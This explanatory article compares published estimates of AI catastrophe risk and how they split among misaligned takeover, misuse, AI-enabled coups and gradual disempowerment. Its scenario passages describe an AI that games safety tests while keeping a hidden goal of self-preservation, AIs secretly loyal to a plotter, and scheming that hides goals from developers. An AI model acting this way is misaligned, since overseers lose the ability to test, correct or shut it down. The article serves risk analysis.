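# How published estimates divide AI risk among misalignment, misuse, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment

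## What exactly is being divided?

Published estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually give one probability, which people in the field often call p(doom), that advanced AI leads to a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Some people who give an estimate also divide it by source: AI systems that escape human control, people who use AI to kill on a large scale, people who use AI to take power, and a slow loss of human influence that nobody planned. Two people can agree on the total and disagree about nearly all of its parts. To compare their figures, a reader has to know what each person counts as a catastrophe and which events each person assigns to each source.

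### The outcomes

Human extinction is the narrowest outcome that estimates refer to, and the least open to dispute. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. It would count as one if billions of people lived on under a regime that nobody could ever remove. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses nearly the same definition: extinction, or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

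In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys several usable definitions, which differ partly in whether they judge a catastrophe *ex post*, by how things turned out, or *ex ante*, by what one should have expected at the time. The choice hardly matters for extinction, but it does for a dictatorship. A coup that will probably prove permanent may count as a catastrophe on the day it succeeds (*ex ante*), or only if no later generation ever undoes it (*ex post*).

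Permanent disempowerment is the kind of existential catastrophe in which people survive, at least for a while, but can't steer events. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They describe a relative version, in which people stay wealthy while AI systems come to make most of the decisions, and an absolute version, in which people struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy looks rich. They regard even the relative version as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who thinks people lose little if they stay comfortable but have no influence would exclude the relative version, and that alone would lower their estimate of total risk.

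Mass death is another threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risk as a subset. According to *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the collapse of civilisation is existential only if it is global and irreversible.

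### The four sources

Misaligned takeover means that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates it with a company that puts a new system through many safety tests and retrains it until it passes. The system learns to pass the tests, but it also acquires a goal of preserving itself, which the retraining fails to remove. The company deploys it, and once users depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive, the system secures its own hardware and begins to pursue goals that people would never have approved.

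Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. In another of the stories in the same overview, a biology model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group that had failed for years to engineer a virus uses it to design, make and spread one. The story ends with millions of deaths and leaves open whether anyone contains the virus, so it clearly describes mass death but only possibly an existential catastrophe. Misuse's share of the risk can depend heavily on which of these is the threshold. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions at 10%, thinks one such pandemic in ten would end civilisation for good, and puts the chance of misaligned takeover at 5%. Misuse then makes up two thirds of the risk (10 points of 15) if the threshold is mass death, but one sixth (1 point of 6) if it is existential catastrophe.

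A seizure of power occurs when a person or small group uses AI that does what they want to take and keep illegitimate power over a state or the world. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that summarises a longer report, gives the invented example of Nathan Reeves, head of a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks with this hidden loyalty, and combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders.

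Reeves has taken over one country, which falls short of an existential catastrophe. The post suggests that the country leading in AI would be a good base for taking over the rest of the world. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from it should explain why the available means of correction would fail. A forecaster who gives a 14% chance to a successful coup, and thinks half of such coups would become permanent and worldwide, should count 7 percentage points toward a total for existential risk.

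In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a coup or an attack. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' work, which leaves it little material reason to keep them represented. Firms that keep close human oversight also lose business to firms that drop it, and the winners use their money to lobby for rules that suit them. Technical alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or operators intend, would not be enough to stop this, because each system may already be doing what its owner wants.

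### Absolute probability and share

An absolute probability is the chance that a given source causes a catastrophe. A share is the fraction of the total probability of AI catastrophe that comes from that source. Suppose two authors both put the total at 20%, but one attributes half of it to misalignment and the other a quarter. Their shares for misalignment are 50% and 25%, and their absolute probabilities are 10% and 5%.

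| Source | Author A: probability | Author A: share | Author B: probability | Author B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 16% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Misuse | 1% | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Seizure of power | 2% | 10% | 7% | 35% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Total | 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

A and B give similar totals for AI risk but divide them differently. A attributes most of the risk to misalignment. B considers people seizing power the largest single risk, and gives misaligned takeover less than a third of the probability that A does.

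Shares can mislead in the other direction. A third author with a total of 2% and a misalignment share of 80% has the same share as A, but gives misaligned takeover a probability of only 1.6%, well below B's 5%. A share can also rise without the danger rising. If A reads some encouraging research and halves the 16 points to 8, the total falls to 12%, and the share of misuse goes from 5% to just over 8% although A's estimate of the probability of misuse has not changed. Readers need the total as well as the share to tell whether the danger itself has changed.

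### When the parts add up

The probabilities of several sources of risk add up to the total only if the sources are mutually exclusive. If two independent risks have probabilities of 15% and 10%, the chance that both occur is 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5%, and simple addition counts that 1.5% twice. The chance that neither occurs is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, so the chance of at least one is 23.5%, not 25%. Dividing each risk by 23.5% gives shares of about 64% and 43%, which add up to more than 100%.

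Even assuming independence can overstate the combined risk. If the same conditions feed both risks, such as a race in which companies skimp on safety, the two will tend to occur in the same futures and the combined figure falls below 23.5%. In the extreme case, where the smaller risk never occurs without the larger, it is 15%.

An author can avoid this by assigning each bad future to only one source, such as the one that made the loss irreversible. The parts are then mutually exclusive, which is how to read the table for A and B. If their four figures were independent risks instead, A's total would be 19.3% and B's 18.6%. These totals are close to the simple sums because the risks are small. The difference grows quickly for pessimists. Risks of 60% and 50% cannot be mutually exclusive because they add up to more than 100%, but as independent risks they combine to 80%.

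### Cases that fit two boxes

Counting each possible future under only one category does not settle which category it belongs in. For total risk estimates of around 20%, this problem causes far more difficulty than the arithmetic.

The AI in the Reeves story has a hidden loyalty to one person. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan told the researcher Tom Davidson that, as far as he could tell, such an AI is basically the same thing as one that pretends to be aligned. A company that managed to plant a loyalty should therefore fear that its AI was deceiving the company itself. Davidson was unconvinced, because the company would know that its AI *could* deceive but might have good evidence, from studying it closely during training, that it was not inclined to deceive the company. He added that an AI coached to pass particular tests has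 not shown that it can pass tests it wasn't coached for.

Davidson seems right that these are two different things, and the definitions above distinguish them by whose goal the AI serves. If Reeves planted the goal, the case is a seizure of power. If the AI only appears loyal and then keeps the power for itself, it is a misaligned takeover. Filan imagined a plotter who is 95% confident in the AI's loyalty; at that rate, one in twenty such coups would be misaligned takeovers. A case is harder to classify when staff insert a loyalty without the company's knowledge. Davidson thinks those who shape a model's behaviour late in training are especially well placed to do this. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of a report on AI safety and security, defines misalignment as an AI taking actions that it knows the developer did not intend. If "the developer" means the company, a coup by its own engineers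 would count as misalignment under that definition.

A war that AI makes worse, by contrast, may fit none of the categories. In another story from Hendrycks and colleagues, rival militaries hand retaliation over to AI because human officers react too slowly. One system falsely detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems retaliate, and the exchange is over before anyone understands how it began. Nobody meant to cause mass harm, and no AI or dictator ends up in charge. Small changes would make the same war misuse (if a government started it on purpose with AI-designed weapons) or a seizure of power (if the winner went on to rule everyone else). An author who uses only four categories has to force the original version into one of them or leave it out.

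A terrorist releasing a misaligned agent is also hard to classify. About a month after the release of the language model GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent with instructions to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT under malicious use, but their chapter on rogue AIs also covers people who build power-seeking AI with malicious intent, so the same kind of event appears in two of their four categories. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* places some kinds of misuse alongside misalignment and acknowledges that most writers separate them. One reason to call such a release misuse is that the people responsible intend the harm. But if the agent ends up in control and pursues something that even they did not want, the outcome is a misaligned takeover that people helped cause.

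The last case is a slow handover of power to misaligned systems. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require AIs to coordinate in seeking power, whereas the takeover story about the company and its safety tests requires a system with a hidden goal. But that system also gains its power gradually, from users who trust it. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but an author who writes only "loss of control" may mean either or both. A workable test is whether people would still have lost their influence if every AI had faithfully done what its operator wanted. If so, the case belongs to gradual disempowerment.

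These decisions can change a division substantially. Suppose that 4 of B's 7 points for seizure of power stand for coups with secretly loyal AI, and that B adopts Filan's view and counts them as misalignment. Misaligned takeover rises from 5 points to 9, and its share from 25% to 45%. If 3 of B's points for gradual disempowerment concern slow handovers to systems with unintended goals, and B moves those as well, the share reaches 60%. Now suppose that half of A's 16 points for misalignment also describe slow handovers, and that A counts them as gradual disempowerment instead. A's misalignment share drops from 80% to 40%. B now gives misalignment a larger share than A does, though neither author has changed their beliefs about what will happen. The same problem arises in published work. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists overlap between its scenarios among its limitations.

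### Two published classifications

Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, diagrams the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first branch is misaligned power-seeking AI. The second is other sources of existential risk ("x-risk") that AI makes worse. The third is risk factors, conditions such as conflict or a decline in public reasoning that weaken humanity's ability to cope with other risks. The last is conflict between powerful AI systems, which might threaten to create suffering on a vast scale. Hendrycks and colleagues instead sort risks by type of cause, into malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the technology).

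| Source | In Clarke's diagram | In Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Misaligned power-seeking AI | Rogue AIs |
| Misuse | Technology that causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Malicious use |
| Seizure of power | Stable totalitarianism, a form of AI-enabled dystopia | Concentration of power, under malicious use |
| Gradual disempowerment | Value erosion, another form of AI-enabled dystopia | Automated economy and evolutionary pressures, under AI race |
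| War worsened by AI | A risk factor, unless the war is itself the final blow | Mainly AI race |

The third row matters most for comparing numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues call an entrenched regime "top-down" misuse and misuse by citizens "bottom-up", and put both under malicious use. Under that scheme, B's 3 points for misuse and 7 for seizure of power merge into 10, which is half of B's total. The same merger brings A's figure to only 3 points, or 15% of A's total. So an author who gives "misuse" 10% and another who gives it 3% may hold the same view of the risks from terrorists and dictators, and differ only in whether they count dictators under misuse.

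Clarke puts terrorists and dictators on separate branches of his diagram, but its boundaries are also unclear. A commenter named Mauricio proposed grouping totalitarianism and value erosion under "long-term AI misuse" and treating dangerous technology only as a risk factor. The engineered pandemic, most people's first example of misuse, would then no longer count as a source of existential risk. Clarke replied that he had meant cases in which a pathogen kills everyone, and admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Chin, who reviewed a long list of such schemes, calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

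Neither classification comes with probabilities, and it would be hard to give the categories from Hendrycks and colleagues probabilities that add up, because one disaster can have several of the causes they list. In their example, which involves three of the four causes, a company under pressure from a race spends less on information security, so one of its systems leaks and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. They also judge that failure to halt such races would be the most likely reason for an existential catastrophe. A could accept that without lowering the 16 points for misaligned takeover, because the race may explain why a company deployed the system that took over.

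## How do AI safety researchers divide the total?

Clarke's diagram of AI risks has no estimates of this kind, but he helped to collect some in a survey two years before he published it. In August 2020 he, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the survey online to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. A few individuals have since published their own divisions of the risk, usually in a blog post or in a comment on someone else's. The highest of these individuals' totals is about eight times the lowest, and several of them do not think misaligned AI is the largest part of the risk.

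### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause. The answers are therefore shares, whatever total each respondent had in mind. The form offered five scenarios and a box for anything else:

- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
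- "What failure looks like", part 2, after an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and once these are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- "What failure looks like", part 1: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the things people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
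- War: humans fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without advances in AI.
- Misuse: one or more people cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other". The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% between them, although the separate medians for those three add up to at most 37.5%.

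Medians can add up to much less than the total each person assigns when people hold strong but different views. Suppose three respondents each give 50% to a different misalignment scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 5%, and the medians add up to 15%, although each respondent gave misalignment 60% in total. The survey responses were split in a similar way. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and about half gave at least two of them 5% or less. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

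Clarke and his co-authors also found that answers lay an average of 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, so the field was perhaps halfway to complete polarisation. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

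On average, respondents assigned 49% to the three misalignment scenarios, 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to "other". These figures do not quite match the separate means, which would put war and misuse at 30% or more, possibly because some answers did not add up to 100%. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so misalignment's real share was probably somewhat above half.

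Misalignment's share depends on how part 1 of "What failure looks like" is classified, because that scenario resembles gradual disempowerment. Humans may survive, and no single moment makes the loss irreversible. But the AIs pursue something other than what people want, so the scenario counts as misalignment unless an author classifies scenarios by how fast they unfold. Part 1 accounts for 18 of misalignment's 49 points, and without it misalignment falls to just under a third of the total.

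None of the five options mentions a coup or a dictatorship. A respondent who worried about one had to put it under misuse or "other", so the survey has no separate figure for seizure of power.

Most respondents (69%) also gave "Superintelligence", the best-known scenario, a lower probability than they had in the year they entered the field. Clarke and his co-authors warned that these respondents may have found a sudden takeover as plausible in itself as before, but decided that some other catastrophe would happen first.

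The survey is dated. Its respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the same question since.

### Christiano: takeover is about half

Christiano published his own division in April 2023, after people misread figures he had quoted on a podcast. His figures are absolute probabilities for the ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, which he defines as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

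He puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. By takeover he means that AI systems govern the world and people have not managed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. He assigns 15 of the 22 percentage points to takeover by systems that humans build. The other 7 are for cases where those systems do not take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

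He adds 9% for futures in which most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct consequence of building AI or during the rapid change that follows. Another 15% covers other ways humanity could irreversibly ruin its future, such as people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The three parts add up to 46%. They don't overlap, because Christiano describes the 9% as additional to takeover and the 15% as harm done "in some other way". Takeover therefore makes up about 48% of the total, other deaths about 20% and other irreversible failures about 33% (the shares exceed 100% because of rounding). *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) shows the same figures as diagrams of branching futures, though Young warned that some of the flows between branches were guesses.

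The takeover by human-built systems, which is what most alignment research tries to prevent, makes up 15 of the 46 points. That is no more than the catch-all category of dystopias and unwise commitments. Christiano also said that the 15% was the only one of his figures with much connection to his day job. On the rest he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". More than two thirds of his total therefore rests on guesses that he advised readers not to defer to. (He didn't recommend deferring to the 15% either.)

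The division changes when the threshold is the death of most humans. Christiano gives a 20% chance of this within the ten years, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, so takeover accounts for 55% of the risk. His takeover scenarios involve most people dying in that period only half the time, because he thinks AI systems might well care about humans a little, for instance by picking up ordinary morality in training. "Most" means more than half. When a commenter asked about this, Christiano replied that he had treated the 9% for other deaths as if it were also the chance of extinction, which he thought was close to true but imprecise.

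Christiano would describe only part of the 46% as risk from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that AI speeds up technological change in general and that something else then kills people, and he wouldn't say those people died "from AI". Someone who counts only takeover as AI risk would quote his p(doom) as 22%, all of it from misalignment, rather than 46%.

His categories also fit the four sources only loosely. He groups terrorism, which is a form of misuse, with war in the 9%, so his figures imply only that misuse that kills most people makes up less than a fifth of the total. A permanent dictatorship would fall under the 15%, along with collective madness and bad commitments that nobody intended. Slow handovers of power could count as takeover or fall under the 15%, since his definition of takeover requires neither speed nor violence.

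A commenter called yefreitor pointed out to Young that a dictatorship might fit neither category in the diagrams, which sorted all futures into good ones and irreversibly ruined ones. Yefreitor's example was an AI that keeps a single immortal person in power for a thousand years. That future is bad, but it may not be irreversible, since the ruler might mellow with age or go mad. Yefreitor thought a lasting oligarchy far more likely than one-man rule, but the objection applies to both. The 54% left over from Christiano's total is therefore not a 54% chance that things go well.

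### How firm are his figures?

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer the same question with 50%, 66% or 33% on different days without having learned anything new.

Those swings are about a third in either direction. A swing of that size in his takeover figure alone would put it between roughly 15% and 29%, and its share of the total between 38% and 55%. If the other two parts moved the opposite way, the share could be as low as 32% or as high as 64%. His numbers support the claim that takeover and the other two parts combined are of similar size, but they do not establish which is larger.

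These estimates also assume that people will try to prevent the worst outcomes. Christiano put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at 15%, but at 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover, so he expected prevention to remove most of that risk. He was uneasy about the comparison because companies have their own reasons to want AI that behaves well, which makes "no effort" hard to define.

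Christiano gave no such figure for war, terrorism or dystopia, but the effect on shares could be large. If the first takeover has a 50% chance and the other risks stay as likely as before in the futures that escape it, the total rises to about 68%, and takeover of both kinds makes up 79% of it. A low share for misalignment can therefore reflect confidence that people will work on it. A forecaster who thinks the problem is equally hard but expects less work on it will report a much higher share.

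The division also depends on how confident someone is that takeover is a real problem and hard to fix. One commenter put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance fails. Christiano replied that he had little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that someone who was sure it was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling his 22% for takeover and leaving the other risks unchanged would bring the total to 68%, with takeover making up 44 points, or about 65% of it.

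### Ngo: little risk outside takeover

One reply to Christiano, apparently by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of doom. These figures look close to Christiano's but are divided quite differently.

Ngo considered which of two tasks would be done first, solving alignment or taking over the world, and gave 60% to alignment and 40% to takeover. He gave a 10% chance that misuse would be existentially bad, mostly because AI will be very good at making weapons, but saw no particularly strong argument for any specific misuse catastrophe. He set aside 33% for what he called Knightian uncertainty, the chance that whatever happens doesn't fit his categories well.

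He reports 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for the unknown. The last three add up to 100%, so doom must include takeover. Setting aside the unknown third leaves 67%, and a tenth of that (6.7 points) goes to misuse. Of the remaining 60.3 points, 40% (24.1 points) go to takeover and 60% (36.2 points) to a fine outcome. Takeover and misuse together make 30.8%, which rounds to his 31% for doom.

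Takeover makes up about 78% of Ngo's estimate of doom, and misuse about 22%. The 31 already includes the 24, so dividing 24 by their sum would understate takeover's share as 44%.

Takeover's 78% share depends partly on the order of the steps. Ngo's numbers are consistent only if misuse is counted first and the takeover probability is applied to the remaining futures. Reversing the order gives takeover 26.8 percentage points and misuse 4.0. The total is still 30.8%, but takeover's share rises to 87%. The share changes because some futures could lead to either disaster, and the calculation assigns all of those to whichever disaster is counted first.

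The unknown third of futures affects takeover's share more. If half of those futures turned out badly, the chance of a bad outcome would be about 47%, and takeover would account for roughly half of that. If all of them did, takeover's share would fall to 38%. An author who leaves a third of futures unclassified can therefore report a high share for takeover without claiming that it accounts for most of what could go wrong.

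Apart from the unknown third, Ngo thought he differed from Christiano mainly in being more sceptical of existential risks other than takeover. He considered the world "really robust" and thought derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that he also thought the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or failures in which nothing outside the system pushes it back on course. For example, a society that has talked itself into a terrible but stable arrangement may have no reason to change it, whereas the survivors of a war that kills millions have every reason to stop fighting.

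Ngo said he agreed with all of that, so it is odd that his division has no counterpart to Christiano's 15% for other irreversible failures. He may include some of that risk in his unknown third. If so, the two disagree less about what could happen than about whether to name it and give it a number.

Ngo suspected that the similarity between their headline numbers mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. Christiano said his figures added little to his general view that takeover is a real possibility and that a lot will happen in the decade after powerful AI arrives. The difference between a 24% and a 22% chance of takeover is too small to support much of a conclusion. Their difference over risks other than takeover is harder to dismiss, since Christiano assigns these 24 percentage points and Ngo about 7.

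### Critch: most of the risk comes after AI obeys

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives misalignment a larger probability than either of them but still considers it the smaller part of the danger. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch 2024), he puts the chance of human extinction from AI development at 85%. He attributes 35 percentage points (about 41% of the total) to loss of control over one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and 50 points (about 59%) to what he calls industrial dehumanization.

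The two parts come one after the other. Critch thought it 80% likely that developers would build AGI before the end of 2029. He assigned 28 of the 35 points for loss of control to scenarios in which extinction becomes unavoidable before 2030 and everyone is dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, 40 of the 50 points cover scenarios in which extinction becomes unavoidable between 2030 and 2040 and the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

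A commenter asked whether the two could be separate, arguing that AI powerful enough for the first would make the second redundant, because someone would kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, long before the economy squeezed people out. Critch answered that he assigns each future to one cause. If humans lose control of an AI and it then replaces them industry by industry, he counts that toward the 35%, because people could no longer prevent their extinction once they had lost control. He agreed that an extinction completed within the next decade would most likely come from loss of control, but his 50% covers a slower process.

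The second risk applies only to futures in which humanity survives the first, so its 50 percentage points come out of the remaining 65. Critch therefore gives industrial dehumanization a chance of about 77% if humanity survives the arrival of AGI. This claim is much more extreme than the 50% figure suggests, and it requires a mechanism that works even when AI follows instructions.

Critch distinguishes two economies. The machine economy consists of the industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. Once AI can do all the work in the machine economy, that economy can grow without human workers or customers. Critch expects it to keep growing while the human economy declines, until pollution,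 exhausted resources, war or some combination kills everyone.

Most people would object long before that point, but Critch expects between 1% and 10% to tolerate the process willingly, right up to their own deaths. He also thinks the process will make this minority more powerful. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within people's lifetimes. Some hold it on principle, because they see AI as humanity's child or think humans deserve to be replaced. Others merely want to get rich or win a contest and don't look further ahead. People with these different motives can cooperate without saying which one is theirs.

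The evidence for the 1% to 10% figure is thin. Critch reports that he has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and his impression from these private conversations is that more than 1% of developers, perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. The people he talked to are not a random sample of developers, let alone of humanity.

Even if Critch is right about how many there are, they would not necessarily prevail. One commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a slow process would give them years to use that help. For Critch's estimate to hold, competition would have to overcome their opposition in about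 three quarters of the relevant futures. He describes how that could happen but doesn't show that it would happen that often.

The same commenter gave lower probabilities than Critch throughout but agreed with part of the division. The commenter saw no strong reason to think that an early loss of control accounted for more of the existential risk than a slower decline involving many AI systems. One reason was that overseeing the first powerful systems might be technically easy. A reader can therefore reject the 85% total and still accept a split near 41% and 59%.

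Of the four sources, industrial dehumanization comes closest to gradual disempowerment, because humans lose even though AI systems obey them. The fit is imperfect because someone who hates humanity and deliberately steers an automated economy toward human extinction is misusing AI. Critch gives no separate number for such people, or for terrorists and dictators.

### Two rougher divisions

Two other writers give misalignment an even smaller share. One reviewed the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI will "be used" to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If these risks don't overlap, misalignment makes up about a quarter of a total of about 10.6%.

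The reviewer gets 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities. The reviewer thinks it 90% likely that someone builds superintelligent agents and 30% likely that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned. If it does, the reviewer gives a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail too, a 40% chance that no failed takeover attempt frightens people into shutting the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to take over.

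The 8%, by contrast, is a single guess. The reviewer did not separately estimate whether the plotters would get hold of a suitable AI, whether their plan would work, or whether others would stop them after a first attempt. Splitting a risk into steps tends to lower the estimate, because each added step is another point at which the disaster might be averted. The reviewer notes that with an 80% chance at each of the five steps, the misalignment risk would be about a third. Misalignment would then make up four fifths of the total instead of a quarter. Its share here depends at least as much on the method as on the two dangers, and would be more informative if the reviewer had estimated both risks in the same way.

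The other division comes from a commenter in an online debate about gradual disempowerment, who put the chance of "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy at around 40%. The commenter gave a 20% chance of scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its developers, and a 10% chance that scheming leads to a direct takeover once developers take precautions.

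If the 40% and the 10% don't overlap and are the only risks counted, takeover accounts for a fifth of the total. If only half of the 40% were permanent and worldwide, and the rest were left out, takeover's share would rise to a third. The commenter also combined seizure of power with gradual disempowerment, so neither has its own figure.

### The divisions side by side

None of these researchers gives a separate number to each of the four sources. Misalignment is the only source they all separate from the others, and they draw its boundaries differently. Its share of the total ranges from about 20% to 78%, and its absolute probability from 2.6% to 35%. Critch gives misalignment the highest probability, but a share well below Ngo's.

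Some of that range arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. Critch counts only extinction, so the nearest match is Christiano's estimate for the death of most people. Misalignment makes up 55% of Christiano's total and 41% of Critch's, but Critch's probability for it is three times as high. Ngo and the book reviewer also match reasonably well, since both divide an existential catastrophe between misaligned AI and the people who use AI, but their shares are almost reversed.

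| Author | Outcome | Horizon | Numbers | Derived shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents, 2020 (means) | Existential catastrophe, given that AI causes one | None stated | Misalignment scenarios 49%; war and misuse 26%; other 25% | The same, since the answers are already shares |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete | Takeover 22%; other deaths 9%; other failures 15%; total 46% | Takeover 48%; other deaths 20%; other failures 33% |
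| Christiano, 2023 | Death of most humans | The same ten years | Takeover 11%; other causes 9%; total 20% | Takeover 55%; other causes 45% |
| Ngo (probable author), 2023 | Takeover or existentially bad misuse | None stated | Takeover 24%; misuse 7%; total 31%; a further 33% unclassified | Takeover 78%; misuse 22% |
| Critch, 2024 | Human extinction | By about 2050 | Loss of control 35%; industrial dehumanization 50%; total 85% | Loss of control 41%; industrial dehumanization 59% |
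| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Near future" for the second figure | Misaligned AI 2.6%; other uses of AI 8%; total 10.6% | Misaligned AI 25%; other uses 75% |
| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | Takeover, disempowerment or loss of democracy | None stated | Takeover 10%; disempowerment and concentrated power 40% | Takeover 20%; the rest 80%, if the two do not overlap |

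## What do wider surveys of experts rank highest?

AI safety researchers have usually thought about misaligned AI for longer than other experts, so the way they divide the risk may not be typical. Three larger groups have answered related questions since 2023: machine learning researchers, specialists in many harms from AI, and a panel that makes regular forecasts. None of them ranked misaligned AI first. But nobody asked these groups to divide the probability of catastrophe among risks, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked safety researchers to do in 2020. A risk can rank high for reasons other than a large share of that probability.

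### What worries machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. They asked a random subset of 1,345 how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the most answers of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

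- AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsens economic inequality: 71%

AI with badly set goals ranked below all five. Each scenario on the list worried more than 30% of respondents to that degree, so the figure for badly set goals was between 30% and 71%. In the next survey, fourteen months later, it was 46%.

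The engineered virus scenario is a clear case of misuse. The scenario about authoritarian rulers is close to a seizure of power, although these rulers already hold power and use AI to keep it. The top two scenarios, deepfakes and manipulated opinion, fit none of the four sources. They could make a society worse at handling other dangers, which Clarke would call a risk factor, but few people expect them to end civilisation by themselves.

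Other answers in the same survey suggest that these researchers take misalignment seriously but don't expect its most alarming form, in which AI systems seek power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Respondents rated taking actions to attain power the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. After reading a short argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, though they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

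### Why a concern rating is not a share

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely, would be disastrous, or both.

A researcher could be certain that deepfakes will spread and do a lot of damage, but see no chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe. The same researcher could give misaligned AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and see no other way for AI to do so. This person might well rate deepfakes an extreme concern and misaligned AI a lesser one, because 5% is small and deepfakes are already here, even though misalignment would make up all the existential risk they see from AI. If every respondent thought this way, deepfakes would top the list, as they do now.

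Each percentage is also a share of respondents, who could call as many scenarios concerning as they liked, so the top five alone add up to 382%. Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% would not help, because the result would depend on how the organisers had written the list. If they had replaced one scenario about badly set goals with four, such as a sudden takeover and a slow one, each might still have worried 46% of respondents. Misalignment's apparent share would then have nearly quadrupled relative to everything else, without any respondent changing their mind.

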